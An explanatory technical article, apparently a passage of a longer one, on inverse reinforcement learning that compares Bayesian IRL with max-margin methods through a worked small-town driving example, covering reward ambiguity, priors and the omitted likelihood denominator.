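# Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Max-Margin Methods: Generative and Discriminative Ways to Learn a Reward

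## What is reward learning, and why does behaviour leave the reward open?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each situation the agent can be in, higher for better. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of finding behaviour that scores well under a given reward function. Researchers use IRL to model how people and animals make decisions, and to train robots on tasks that are easier to show than to specify.

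Two families of methods dominate the older literature. Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions, while max-margin methods return a single reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour earns more reward than the alternatives by some margin. Both exist because even perfect demonstrations are compatible with many reward functions.

Rewards can be hard to write down, which is a reason to infer them instead. A driver, for example, trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A hand-written reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say they can drive competently but do not believe they could specify those weights. In practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks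 right.

### A driver in a small town

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a discount factor and a reward function.

A driver starts at a junction in a small town and can reach the car park by the ring road, which has two stretches, or by the high street, which has one. Once parked, the car stays there for good. The states are the junction, the two ring-road stretches, the high street and the car park. The driver has a real choice only at the junction, where the two actions are taking the ring road and taking the high street. Every move succeeds in this example, but an MDP can also include chance, such as a closed lane that sends the car elsewhere one time in ten.

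A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or a probability for each action. Its value from a given state is the expected total reward from following it onwards, where a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ as much as an immediate one. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and later rewards count more as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the steps never end. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

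The quantity that matters most in what follows is $Q^*$, the optimal action value: the expected discounted reward of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. Write $j$ for the reward at the junction, $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two ring-road stretches, $h$ for the high street and $d$ for each step in the car park. Then

$$Q^*(\text{junction, ring road}) = j + 0.9\,r_1 + 0.81\,r_2 + 7.29\,d$$

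$$Q^*(\text{junction, high street}) = j + 0.9\,h + 8.1\,d$$

A policy is optimal exactly when it picks, in every state, an action with the highest $Q^*$. If the car park has reward 1 and everywhere else has reward 0, taking the high street is worth 8.1 and taking the ring road is worth 7.29. The ring road is worth less because the driver reaches the car park a step later, so its reward counts for less.

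Real problems have far too many states to give each its own reward, so most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In the town, the features might be "on the ring road", "on the high street" and "parked". Each is 1 or 0 in any given state and has one weight in $w$. Because expectations are linear, the value of a policy $\pi$ is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the policy's feature expectations, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature. From the junction, the ring-road policy has $\mu = (1.71, 0, 7.29)$ and the high-street policy has $\mu = (0, 0.9, 8.1)$. For any given weights, a policy's value depends only on its feature expectations, and a learner can estimate the demonstrator's by averaging over recorded trips. One of Abbeel and Ng's test problems is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and they describe its more than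 16,000 states with 64 features.

### The inverse problem and its two tasks

The problem goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. The learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function the agent is optimizing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated the problem for MDPs, where the learner knows every part of the MDP except the reward and must infer the reward from optimal behaviour. Sometimes the learner has the complete policy, but more realistically it has a finite set of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the demonstrator went through.

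Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two goals of reward learning. The first is to estimate the reward accurately for its own sake, as when a psychologist models an animal's learning, or a poker program works out how much an opponent cares about money and which hands the opponent favours. The second is apprenticeship learning, which uses the demonstrations to decide how to act.

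An apprentice could simply copy the demonstrator's actions, but learning a reward can help it act in situations the demonstrator never faced. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If the robot copies the demonstrator, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection but not what to do at intersections the demonstrator never visited. If it instead infers a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets it has no demonstrations of. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) cites Russell's related argument that even a small change in the environment's dynamics can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still describes what the agent is after.

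Apprenticeship learning, however, can succeed even if the apprentice never learns the true reward. Suppose the demonstrator's weight vector has length at most 1, and the apprentice finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the two policies then differ in value by at most $\epsilon$ under the true reward.

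So the two tasks need different measures of error, and the obvious ones are misleading. Suppose the driver's true reward is 1 in the car park and −1 on the high street. The ring road is then worth 7.29 and the high street 7.2, so the driver takes the ring road. A learner that guesses −0.8 for the high street is numerically close to the true reward but picks the wrong route, while one that guesses 100 and −100 is far off but picks the right route. Counting wrong actions is not much better, because the first learner is wrong at the only junction in town yet loses just 0.09 out of 7.29, whereas in another town one wrong turn could ruin the trip. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring the value that the learned policy loses under the true reward. This is sensible for apprenticeship, but computing it requires knowing the true reward, so it is useful for testing methods but not for applying them.

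### How little one choice reveals

Now suppose an observer sees the driver take the ring road and assumes that the choice was optimal. Subtracting one $Q^*$ from the other and dividing by 0.9 leaves everything the observer has learned:

$$r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 \;\ge\; h + 0.9\,d$$

The junction's own reward has dropped out, since both routes collect it. Here are some candidates, with zero for any place not mentioned.

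| Reward | Left side | Right side | Optimal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-road stretches +1 each | 1.9 | 0 | Ring road |
| High street −1 | 0 | −1 | Ring road |
| Car park +1, high street −1 | 0 | −0.1 | Ring road |
| Car park +1 | 0 | 0.9 | High street |
| −1 everywhere until parked | −1.9 | −1 | High street |
| +1 everywhere, car park included | 1.9 | 1.9 | Either |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | Either |

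The observation shows that this driver is not simply in a hurry. But a driver who enjoys the ring road, one who can't stand the high street, and one who wants to arrive but will take a detour to avoid the high street all behave identically.

The last two rows are worse, because they would fit *any* behaviour. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has value zero, so every policy is optimal. If the reward is the same constant $c$ in every state, every policy has value $c/(1-\gamma)$, so they all tie again. (This requires the process to run for ever. If it stops on arrival, a reward of −1 per step favours short routes.) Researchers call these rewards degenerate. An algorithm that only looks for a reward consistent with the demonstrations can return zero and be formally correct.

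Excluding the degenerate rewards does not narrow the choice much. Ramachandran and Amir draw a small MDP in which one action, taken in state $s_1$, leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. The demonstrator takes that action and otherwise keeps heading back to $s_1$. The high reward may be at $s_1$ itself, or it may be at $s_2$ or at $s_3$, with $s_1$ only a good place from which to reach it. All three are sensible explanations of the behaviour.

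### The region of rewards that fit a policy

The inequality for the town is an instance of a general result. Ng and Russell characterized the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Write $R$ for the vector of state rewards, $P_a(s)$ for the row of next-state probabilities after action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_\pi$ for the matrix of such rows when the agent follows $\pi$. Then $\pi$ is optimal if and only if

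$$\big(P_\pi(s) - P_a(s)\big)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

for every state $s$ and every action $a$ that $\pi$ does not take there.

The value vector of a policy $\pi$ satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The second factor, applied to $R$, therefore gives the state values under $\pi$. The first factor compares where the policy's action leads with where the alternative leads. The condition is that no single deviation, followed by a return to the policy, leads to states of higher value on average. Since the learner knows the transition probabilities, each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $n(k-1)$ of these inequalities.

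Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the inequalities for rewards that also depend on actions, and call the set of rewards that satisfy them the reward optimality region. Each inequality keeps the half of reward space on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the region is where all these halves overlap. It is a convex cone, so multiplying a reward in it by a positive number, or adding two rewards in it, gives another reward in it. The town has only one inequality, so a perfectly observed policy eliminates exactly half of the space. More junctions add more inequalities and usually make the cone narrower, but it still contains infinitely many rewards. Adding a constant to every state's reward also keeps the reward in the region, and some other changes, such as potential shaping, leave optimal behaviour unchanged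 too.

The amount of room in the cone depends on the policy. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the coefficients of each inequality as a point, so that finding a reward means finding a plane through the origin with all the points on one side. If the points can all lie strictly on one side, infinitely many rewards make the policy strictly better than every alternative. If some point lies on every such plane, the policy can at best tie. With rewards on states, constant rewards satisfy every inequality with equality, which rules out the paper's third case, where no nonzero reward fits. For some policies, though, *only* constant rewards fit. Suppose a driver stays in whichever of two car parks he happens to be in, although he could move to the other without penalty. Staying is optimal in both only if each gives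 at least as much reward as the other, so their rewards must be equal.

All of this assumes the whole policy is known. With only a few trajectories, the observer doesn't know what the demonstrator would do in unvisited states, and the set of compatible rewards is a union of cones, one for each way of filling in the missing actions. That union need not be convex. Suppose the driver passes up a car park worth 0.8, turns onto a road that leads to two others, equally far away, and drives out of sight. One of the two must be worth at least 0.8. Values of 1 and 0 fit, and so do 0 and 1, but their average, 0.5 and 0.5, does not. Averaging plausible rewards can therefore produce an implausible one, which is a concern for methods that summarize a distribution by its mean.

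### Keep the candidates or choose among them

Once the optimal policy is fully known, more demonstrations of it cannot shrink the region of rewards consistent with it. Narrowing the region further requires information from outside the data, and there are two main ways to add it.

Among all rewards in the region, Ng and Russell choose one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. They set this up as a linear program. This excludes the zero reward whenever the region contains a reward that separates the policies, since all policies are equally good under the zero reward. Max-margin methods grew out of this idea, and they output a single reward.

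Ramachandran and Amir conclude instead that a typical problem contains too little information to justify one answer. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that describes the learner's beliefs before it sees any behaviour, and update it using the demonstrations. Rewards that explain the behaviour about equally well then keep probability in proportion to the prior. The prior is as much an outside assumption as the margin, but the output still includes the learner's remaining uncertainty.

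This ambiguity can matter when the roads change. Suppose the town opens a bypass, a single stretch with a reward of zero that leads straight to the car park. A driver who values the car park at 1 and the high street at −1 switches to the bypass, which is worth 8.1 to them, compared with 7.29 for the ring road. A driver who values the car park and each stretch of ring road at 1 stays on the ring road, which is worth 9 to them. Before the bypass opened, both drivers took the same route every day. A method that had settled on one of these rewards would predict one route with no sign of doubt, while a distribution split evenly between the two rewards would give each route a probability of one half.

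## What do "generative" and "discriminative" mean for reward learning?

Keeping a distribution over rewards and picking one reward by a margin resemble two approaches to classification (assigning labels to inputs) that statisticians had already distinguished. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, define a generative classifier as one that learns the joint probability $p(x, y)$ of inputs $x$ and labels $y$, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely label for a given input. A discriminative classifier models $p(y \mid x)$ directly or learns a map from inputs to labels, so unlike a generative classifier, it does not model how the inputs arise.

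Suppose an observer in the small town wants to tell taxis from private cars. A log of 100 trips contains 30 by taxis, 24 of which took the ring road, and 70 by private cars, 28 of which did. A generative classifier estimates how common taxis are (0.3) and how often each kind of vehicle takes the ring road (0.8 and 0.4). For a new car on the ring road, it compares $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ with $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$ and predicts "private car". A discriminative classifier directly estimates the share of taxis among cars on the ring road, which is 24 out of 52, or 46%, so it also predicts "private car".

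The two approaches can disagree when the generative model's assumptions about the inputs are wrong. Suppose the ring road has two cameras, and every car that passes one also passes the other. Naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier, assumes that the features are independent within each class, so it counts the same evidence twice. For a car that passes both cameras, it compares $0.3 \times 0.8^2 = 0.192$ with $0.7 \times 0.4^2 = 0.112$ and classifies the car as a taxi. More data won't fix this. Logistic regression, the discriminative counterpart, fits the weights on the two cameras so that the predicted share of taxis matches the true share, and the probability of a taxi stays at 46%.

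Ng and Jordan proved that, with unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes. But naive Bayes can get close to its own unlimited-data accuracy with far fewer examples. Under some conditions, the number it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features. So the generative method can do better on small datasets and worse on large ones, and their experiments supported this. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theory to more than two classes. When they trained both classifiers on features from pre-trained vision models, naive Bayes always converged faster, and which classifier did better switched with dataset size when the models had been pre-trained with supervision. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025),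 in *Generative or Discriminative?*, found that the pattern varies with architecture among transformer text classifiers.

The theorems don't establish that Bayesian IRL needs fewer demonstrations or that max-margin methods do better once there are many. They compare two linear classifiers trained on labelled examples, whereas an IRL learner isn't given examples labelled with their true rewards.

### How the analogy entered IRL

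*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) likens the relation between IRL and its own method, maximum margin planning (MMP), to the one between generative and discriminative learning. MMP looks for reward weights under which the demonstrated route scores higher than every alternative, with a wider margin for worse alternatives.

They were comparing how much each method assumes. As they describe it, IRL by feature matching suits a learner who believes that the demonstrator acts nearly optimally in an MDP, and who can nearly match the demonstrator's feature expectations. Matching all of them is a strong requirement, because it makes the learner near-optimal for every reward that is linear in the features. MMP aims only to reproduce the behaviour, and they call it "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function". One loss they suggest counts the places that the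 planned route visits and the demonstrator's route does not. The learned reward is then a way to make a planner produce the right routes, and this aim would still make sense if the demonstrator had no reward function.

The most direct discriminative approach is to drop the reward and train a classifier to predict the next move. Ratliff and colleagues tried this as well as MMP. Their classifier typically predicted 70–85% of individual moves correctly, but the resulting paths matched the demonstrations poorly. An MDP is useful to MMP because it connects the separate moves into a route, whether or not the demonstrator was solving an MDP.

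The comparison fits the discriminative side less well. The feature matching they had in mind was Abbeel and Ng's, which has no probability model of how the demonstrator behaves. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outscores all the policies found so far by the largest margin. Abbeel and Ng point out that a support vector machine, the standard max-margin classifier, can solve this step if the demonstrator's feature expectations are labelled 1 and those of the earlier policies −1. The margin isn't essential to the algorithm, since they also give a variant that uses geometric projection instead, but that variant doesn't model behaviour either. They also don't require the demonstrator to be optimal.

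So the original "generative" example was itself largely a max-margin method. Bayesian IRL, which fits the description much better, appeared a year later.

### How generative is Bayesian IRL?

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator's reward is drawn from a known prior, and that the demonstrator's actions then depend on that reward through the Boltzmann likelihood. Under this likelihood, an action's probability is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*)$, where the rationality coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks high-value actions. This has the same structure as the taxi example, with the reward as the label and the behaviour as the input, and the learner applies Bayes' rule in the same way.

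However, the taxi log records which vehicles were taxis, so the observer can count how often taxis take the ring road. An IRL learner cannot count how often people with a given reward take it, because its data never include anyone's reward. It has to assume how behaviour depends on reward, and a wrong assumption is therefore harder to detect.

The model also leaves out part of the behaviour. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, $\rho$ for the distribution of starting states and $T$ for the transition probabilities. The full probability of the trajectory under a reward $R$ is

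$$p(\tau \mid R) = \rho(s_1)\,\prod_t p(a_t \mid s_t, R)\,\prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Only the middle factor depends on the reward. The other factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancel, so the likelihood can omit them (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

Suppose that when a driver chooses the ring road, a closed lane diverts them onto the high street one time in ten. The learner considers two rewards equally likely in advance. The first is 1 in the car park, and the second is the same but with −1 on the high street. With $\beta = 1$, the driver chooses the ring road with probability 0.33 under the first reward and 0.52 under the second. The learner multiplies both probabilities by 0.1 if the car is then diverted, and by 0.9 if it isn't. Their ratio stays the same, so either way the learner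 gives the second reward a probability of about 0.62, based only on the driver's choice.

The transition probabilities still matter because they help determine $Q^*$. Without the risk of a diversion, for instance, the driver with the first reward would choose the ring road with probability 0.31 instead of 0.33. The cancellation also requires the learner to know these probabilities. If it had to estimate them from the same trips, the observed diversions would be informative again. The starting state cancels only if we assume it is independent of the reward. Someone who hates the high street may have chosen to live near the ring road, but the model treats their address as given.

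Bayesian IRL is therefore generative about choices but not about states. Its model of choices can also be read as discriminative. If the state is the input $x$ and the action is the label $y$, the Boltzmann likelihood is a model of $p(y \mid x)$. With only two actions, it has the form of logistic regression, and the difference between their $Q^*$ values determines the probability. Ng and Jordan count fitting such a conditional probability as discriminative, although they consider direct minimization of classification errors closer to the spirit of the term. The notation in the 2007 paper obscures the fact that the likelihood is conditional on the state, since it gives a probability for each state–action pair. Choi and Kim write the same likelihood as the probability of an action given the state and the reward.

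So the label depends on what we take the learner to be predicting. Because IRL aims to infer the reward, "generative" seems the more natural description, though it doesn't mean that the method models everything in the data.

### A model of behaviour and a distribution over rewards

The usual contrast between Bayesian IRL and MMP combines two separate questions, whether the method has a probability model of behaviour and whether it returns a distribution over rewards or a single one. Two other methods have a probability model but return a single reward. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which Choi and Kim apply to IRL, uses the posterior from Bayesian IRL but returns only the reward where its density is highest. Maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) IRL, from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), assigns probabilities to whole paths but fits a single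 set of reward weights.

| Method | Probability model of behaviour? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL | Yes, over the actions in each state | Distribution over rewards |
| MAP estimation | Yes, the same one in its basic form | Single reward |
| MaxEnt IRL | Yes, over whole paths | Single reward |
| MMP | No | Single reward |

Researchers group these methods differently. *Density Matching Reward Learning* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2016) separates margin-based methods from probabilistic ones, which puts MaxEnt IRL with Bayesian IRL. Bajgar and colleagues care about uncertainty, so they separate methods that return a posterior from those that return a point estimate, which puts MaxEnt IRL with MMP.

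If Bayesian IRL beats MMP in an experiment, the cause could be its model of an imperfect demonstrator or its use of a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Comparing Bayesian IRL with MAP estimation under the same prior and likelihood isolates the effect of keeping the distribution. MAP estimation and MMP both return a single reward, so comparing them holds the type of output fixed, but they may still differ in other ways, such as how they penalize large weights.

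Because MMP has no probability model, it can predict a new path but can't compute the probability of a demonstrated one, as Ziebart and colleagues note. When they tested several methods on taxi routes, they could score MMP on how well its predicted routes matched the real ones, but not on the probability it assigned to the real ones. The "no" in the table describes MMP as its inventors presented it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) mentions Choi and Kim's proposal to interpret MMP and several other methods in Bayesian terms, but finding a likelihood that reproduces a method's answer doesn't mean the original method used one.

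A probability model isn't necessarily generative in the statistical sense. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, describe MaxEnt IRL as an extension of conditional random fields, which are standard discriminative models for labelling sequences. MaxEnt IRL's path probabilities include transition probabilities, but it takes those as given rather than learning them.

Every method in the table that returns a distribution over rewards uses a model of behaviour. A learner can return a *set* of rewards without such a model, such as the reward optimality region, but this doesn't show which rewards in the set are more probable. Restricting a prior to the region would give them probabilities, but it would require assuming that the demonstrator never makes a mistake, which is itself a model of behaviour.

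### Other uses of the words

In adversarial imitation learning, a *discriminator* is a classifier trained to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the apprentice's. The apprentice's policy is the generator, and it is trained to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng's support vector machine step similarly separates the demonstrator from earlier policies. A discriminator's output can guide the apprentice during training, but it isn't necessarily a lasting description of what the demonstrator wants. If the apprentice imitates perfectly, even the best possible discriminator cannot tell the two apart, and it gives every action the same score.

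Research on language models uses the words differently again, with "generative" referring to generating text. There, a reward model evaluates a language model's responses so that training can favour the better ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classes a reward model as discriminative if it has an added layer that outputs a numerical score, and as generative if it relies on next-token prediction, either to write a critique or to supply token probabilities. *RRC* (2026) makes much the same division, and *RightDiff* (2026) describes generative reward models as writing a free-form judgement before giving a preference. Some systems combine the two. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a "generator" writes out reasoning about the candidate responses, and a "discriminator" uses this reasoning to score the responses.

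These labels can even reverse the ones from IRL. Developers commonly train discriminative reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, which assumes that a judge prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two scores. This is the Boltzmann likelihood for two options, with $\beta = 1$ and the scores in place of $Q^*$. A "discriminative" reward model trained this way therefore has the kind of choice model that makes Bayesian IRL look generative. A "generative" reward model that reads two responses and writes a verdict takes the responses as given and predicts only the judgement, which Ng and Jordan would call discriminative.

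## How does Bayesian IRL turn demonstrations into a distribution over rewards?

Ramachandran and Amir give every possible reward a probability because three different rewards explain the behaviour in their example MDP. They get this probability by combining the prior with a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions if the demonstrator had that reward.

Suppose a driver in the town takes the ring road, and the learner considers three rewards. All three give 1 in the car park. "Parking only" gives 0 everywhere else, "avoids the high street" also gives −1 on the high street, and "likes the ring road" also gives 1 on each ring-road stretch.

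### Assumptions about the demonstrator

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximize total reward and isn't, for example, exploring by trying random actions. A driver who takes the ring road once to find out how long it takes would violate this assumption. They also assume that the demonstrator's policy is stationary, meaning it doesn't change over time or depend on what happened earlier, which rules out a driver who alternates between the two routes for variety. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal, and could be an agent that learned its policy by reinforcement learning.

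Because the policy is stationary, they treat the observed actions as independent once the reward is given:

$$P(\text{actions} \mid R) = \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Ten trips through the junction then count as ten separate pieces of evidence, which can make the learner overconfident. If the driver chose the route once and has taken it out of habit since, ten trips provide little more evidence than one.

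### From choices to a posterior

The Boltzmann likelihood of each action is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the actions available in the state. With two actions, this equals $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the $Q^*$ of the chosen action minus the $Q^*$ of the other. Bayes' theorem then makes the posterior probability of each reward proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. Here are the results for the town with $\beta = 1$ and equal prior probabilities.

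| Reward | $Q^*$, ring road | $Q^*$, high street | Chance of ring road | Posterior after 1 ring-road trip | Posterior after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking only | 7.29 | 8.10 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| Avoids the high street | 7.29 | 7.20 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Likes the ring road | 9.00 | 8.10 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.96 |

The ring road is optimal under both of the last two rewards, so the inequality from the first section can't distinguish them. The Boltzmann likelihood can, because it depends on how much better the ring road is. A driver who gains only 0.09 from it would take the high street almost half the time, so ten ring-road trips in a row suggest a stronger preference. If the driver had taken each route five times, "avoids the high street" would have the highest posterior.

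The rationality coefficient $\beta$ determines how strongly the learner treats each choice as evidence about the reward. At $\beta = 0$, the demonstrator acts at random and the posterior equals the prior. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of a suboptimal action falls towards zero, and the posterior approaches the prior restricted to rewards under which every observed action is optimal, apart from an adjustment for ties. The data cannot determine both $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

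Bajgar and colleagues note that the likelihood also stays the same if every action's $Q^*$ in a state rises by the same amount. Adding a constant to the reward of every state has this effect, so only the prior can make one such reward more probable than another, however many trips the learner observes.

### What each prior assumes

Ramachandran and Amir mostly propose priors in which the rewards of different states are independent draws from one distribution. They justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume no more structure than the available information supports.

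The simplest prior is uniform between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, which suits a learner that knows only the range of the rewards. If there is no natural limit, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" suggests a prior that gives every reward vector the same density. This prior is "improper", meaning that it integrates to infinity and so isn't a true probability distribution. Improper priors often still produce a proper posterior, but this one can't with the full Boltzmann likelihood, because adding any constant to all the rewards changes neither the prior density nor the likelihood. The posterior therefore also integrates to infinity and has no mean.

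Gaussian and Laplace priors suit problems where most states have negligible rewards. Both peak at zero, with densities proportional to $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$ and $e^{-|r|/2\sigma}$ respectively. The Laplace prior penalizes rewards concentrated in a few places less than the Gaussian does. For example, a reward of 2 could lie entirely on one of the two ring-road stretches or be split evenly between them. The Laplace prior gives both cases the same density, because the absolute values have the same sum. A Gaussian prior with $\sigma = 1$ gives the even split 2.7 times the density.

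The choice of prior matters most when there are few demonstrations. Suppose the learner weights the three candidate reward functions in the town by a Laplace prior, with density proportional to $e^{-|r|}$ in each place. After one ring-road trip, "parking only" has a posterior probability of 0.52, and "likes the ring road" has only 0.16 because it assigns nonzero rewards to three places. This reverses the order in the table. After ten trips, "likes the ring road" is again the most probable, at 0.89.

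For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta prior:

$$P(r) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tfrac{r}{R_{\max}}}\,\sqrt{1-\tfrac{r}{R_{\max}}}}$$

This prior has peaks at both ends of the range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, so it favours rewards that are clearly high or clearly low. But it is symmetric, so a learner using it would expect as many high-reward states as low-reward ones, with about a fifth of all states in the top tenth of the range. An asymmetric Beta distribution fits the paper's description better. With parameters 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, the density still has two peaks, but the average reward is a tenth of the maximum.

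The Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, drops the assumption of independence. Ramachandran and Amir designed it for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no facts describes each state, including where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in one fact are neighbours, and neighbours often have similar rewards. Once the agent picks up the treasure chest, for instance, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. The prior is

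$$P(R) \propto \exp\Big(-J \sum_{(s,s')} R(s)R(s') \;-\; H \sum_s R(s)\Big)$$

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. $J$ controls how strongly neighbouring rewards are linked, and $H$ shifts all the rewards up or down. With the signs as they print them, $J$ has to be negative for neighbours to tend to agree. A positive $J$ would favour opposite rewards in neighbouring states. The rewards also need a bounded range, since otherwise a negative $J$ would make the density grow without limit.

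To test this prior, they generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. In games with up to about 1,000 states, the Ising prior recovered the rewards significantly more accurately than uniform and Gaussian priors did. This is good evidence that domain knowledge can help. However, they chose the prior with these games in mind and measured only the distance from the true reward. As the first section showed, a closer reward doesn't guarantee a better policy.

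### The missing denominator

The formulas that Ramachandran and Amir give for the posterior have a problem. They write the likelihood of one action as $e^{\beta Q^*}/Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a normalizing constant, and the posterior as

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{1}{Z'}\, e^{\beta \sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)}\, P(R)$$

with all the normalizing constants absorbed into $Z'$. They say that $Z'$ is hard to compute but that this doesn't matter, because their sampling algorithm, PolicyWalk, only needs the ratio of the posterior densities of two rewards. That would be right if $Z'$ were the same for every reward. But $Z_i$ is the denominator of the Boltzmann likelihood, a sum over the $Q^*$ values of all the actions, and those values depend on the reward. It therefore doesn't cancel from the ratio.

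Later papers keep the denominator. Choi and Kim write it in full, as do Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The 2024 paper also separates out the terms that do cancel, which are the transition probabilities and the overall probability of the data.

Without the denominator, the weight of each reward after one ring-road trip from the junction would be its prior probability times $e^{Q^*(\text{ring road})}$, and the value of the high street would no longer matter.

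| Reward | Posterior with the denominator | Posterior without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parking only | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Avoids the high street | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Likes the ring road | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Without the denominator, "parking only" and "avoids the high street" tie because the ring road is worth 7.29 under both, even though taking it is a mistake under the first reward and the correct choice under the second. The learner would therefore find out nothing about the high street from the driver's decision not to take it.

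Dropping the denominator would also lead to the wrong conclusion about the car park. Under the full likelihood, a ring-road trip is evidence against a high reward for parking, since a driver keen to park would have taken the quicker route, but without the denominator the same trip is evidence for a high reward everywhere on the route, including the car park. If we add a fourth candidate that gives 1 in every state, both routes are worth 10 under it, so the full likelihood gives the ring road a probability of only one half. Without the denominator, this degenerate reward has the highest weight of the four, although it would fit any behaviour.

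*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the denominator's role as calibration, meaning that it keeps inference from favouring rewards that simply make every trajectory score higher.

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, studied the same omission in robots that learn from whole trajectories. In their simplest example, a person shows a robot the angle at which to hold a cup, and the robot has to decide whether the person wants it horizontal or vertical. The best angle under the "horizontal" reward scores −5, which is lower than the worst angle under the "vertical" reward, at about −1.6. If the person holds the cup exactly horizontal, with $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, their formulas give "horizontal" a probability of about 95% with the denominator and 3% without it. They also tested three robot tasks, each with 100 simulated people who gave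 three demonstrations, and ignoring the denominator produced the largest errors in every task.

Hoegerman and Losey show that a robot can safely ignore the denominator in the special case where it is the same for every candidate reward. For rewards that are linear in the features, with weight vectors of length 1, the denominator is the same if the feature totals of the possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero. They say this condition is difficult to ensure in practice.

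The omission is easy to fix when there are only a few actions, because PolicyWalk already computes the value of every action in every state, and the denominator is just a short sum over those values. It's unclear from the published formulas whether the code for the 2007 experiments included the denominator, though the paper's proof that the sampler converges quickly also leaves it out. The rest of this section uses the full likelihood.

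### Priors on policies as well as rewards

So far, each reward has led to exactly one policy, because the learner knows $\beta$. Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge that, strictly, the probabilities should also depend on $\beta$, but they treat it as a fixed parameter for simplicity. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) give a more general model in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*. They also criticize the earlier posterior, which they write without the denominator, calling its exponential term an "ad hoc choice".

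Their model has a prior over rewards and, for each reward, a prior over the policies that a demonstrator with that reward might follow. To find the likelihood of a reward, the learner averages the probability of the observed actions over those policies:

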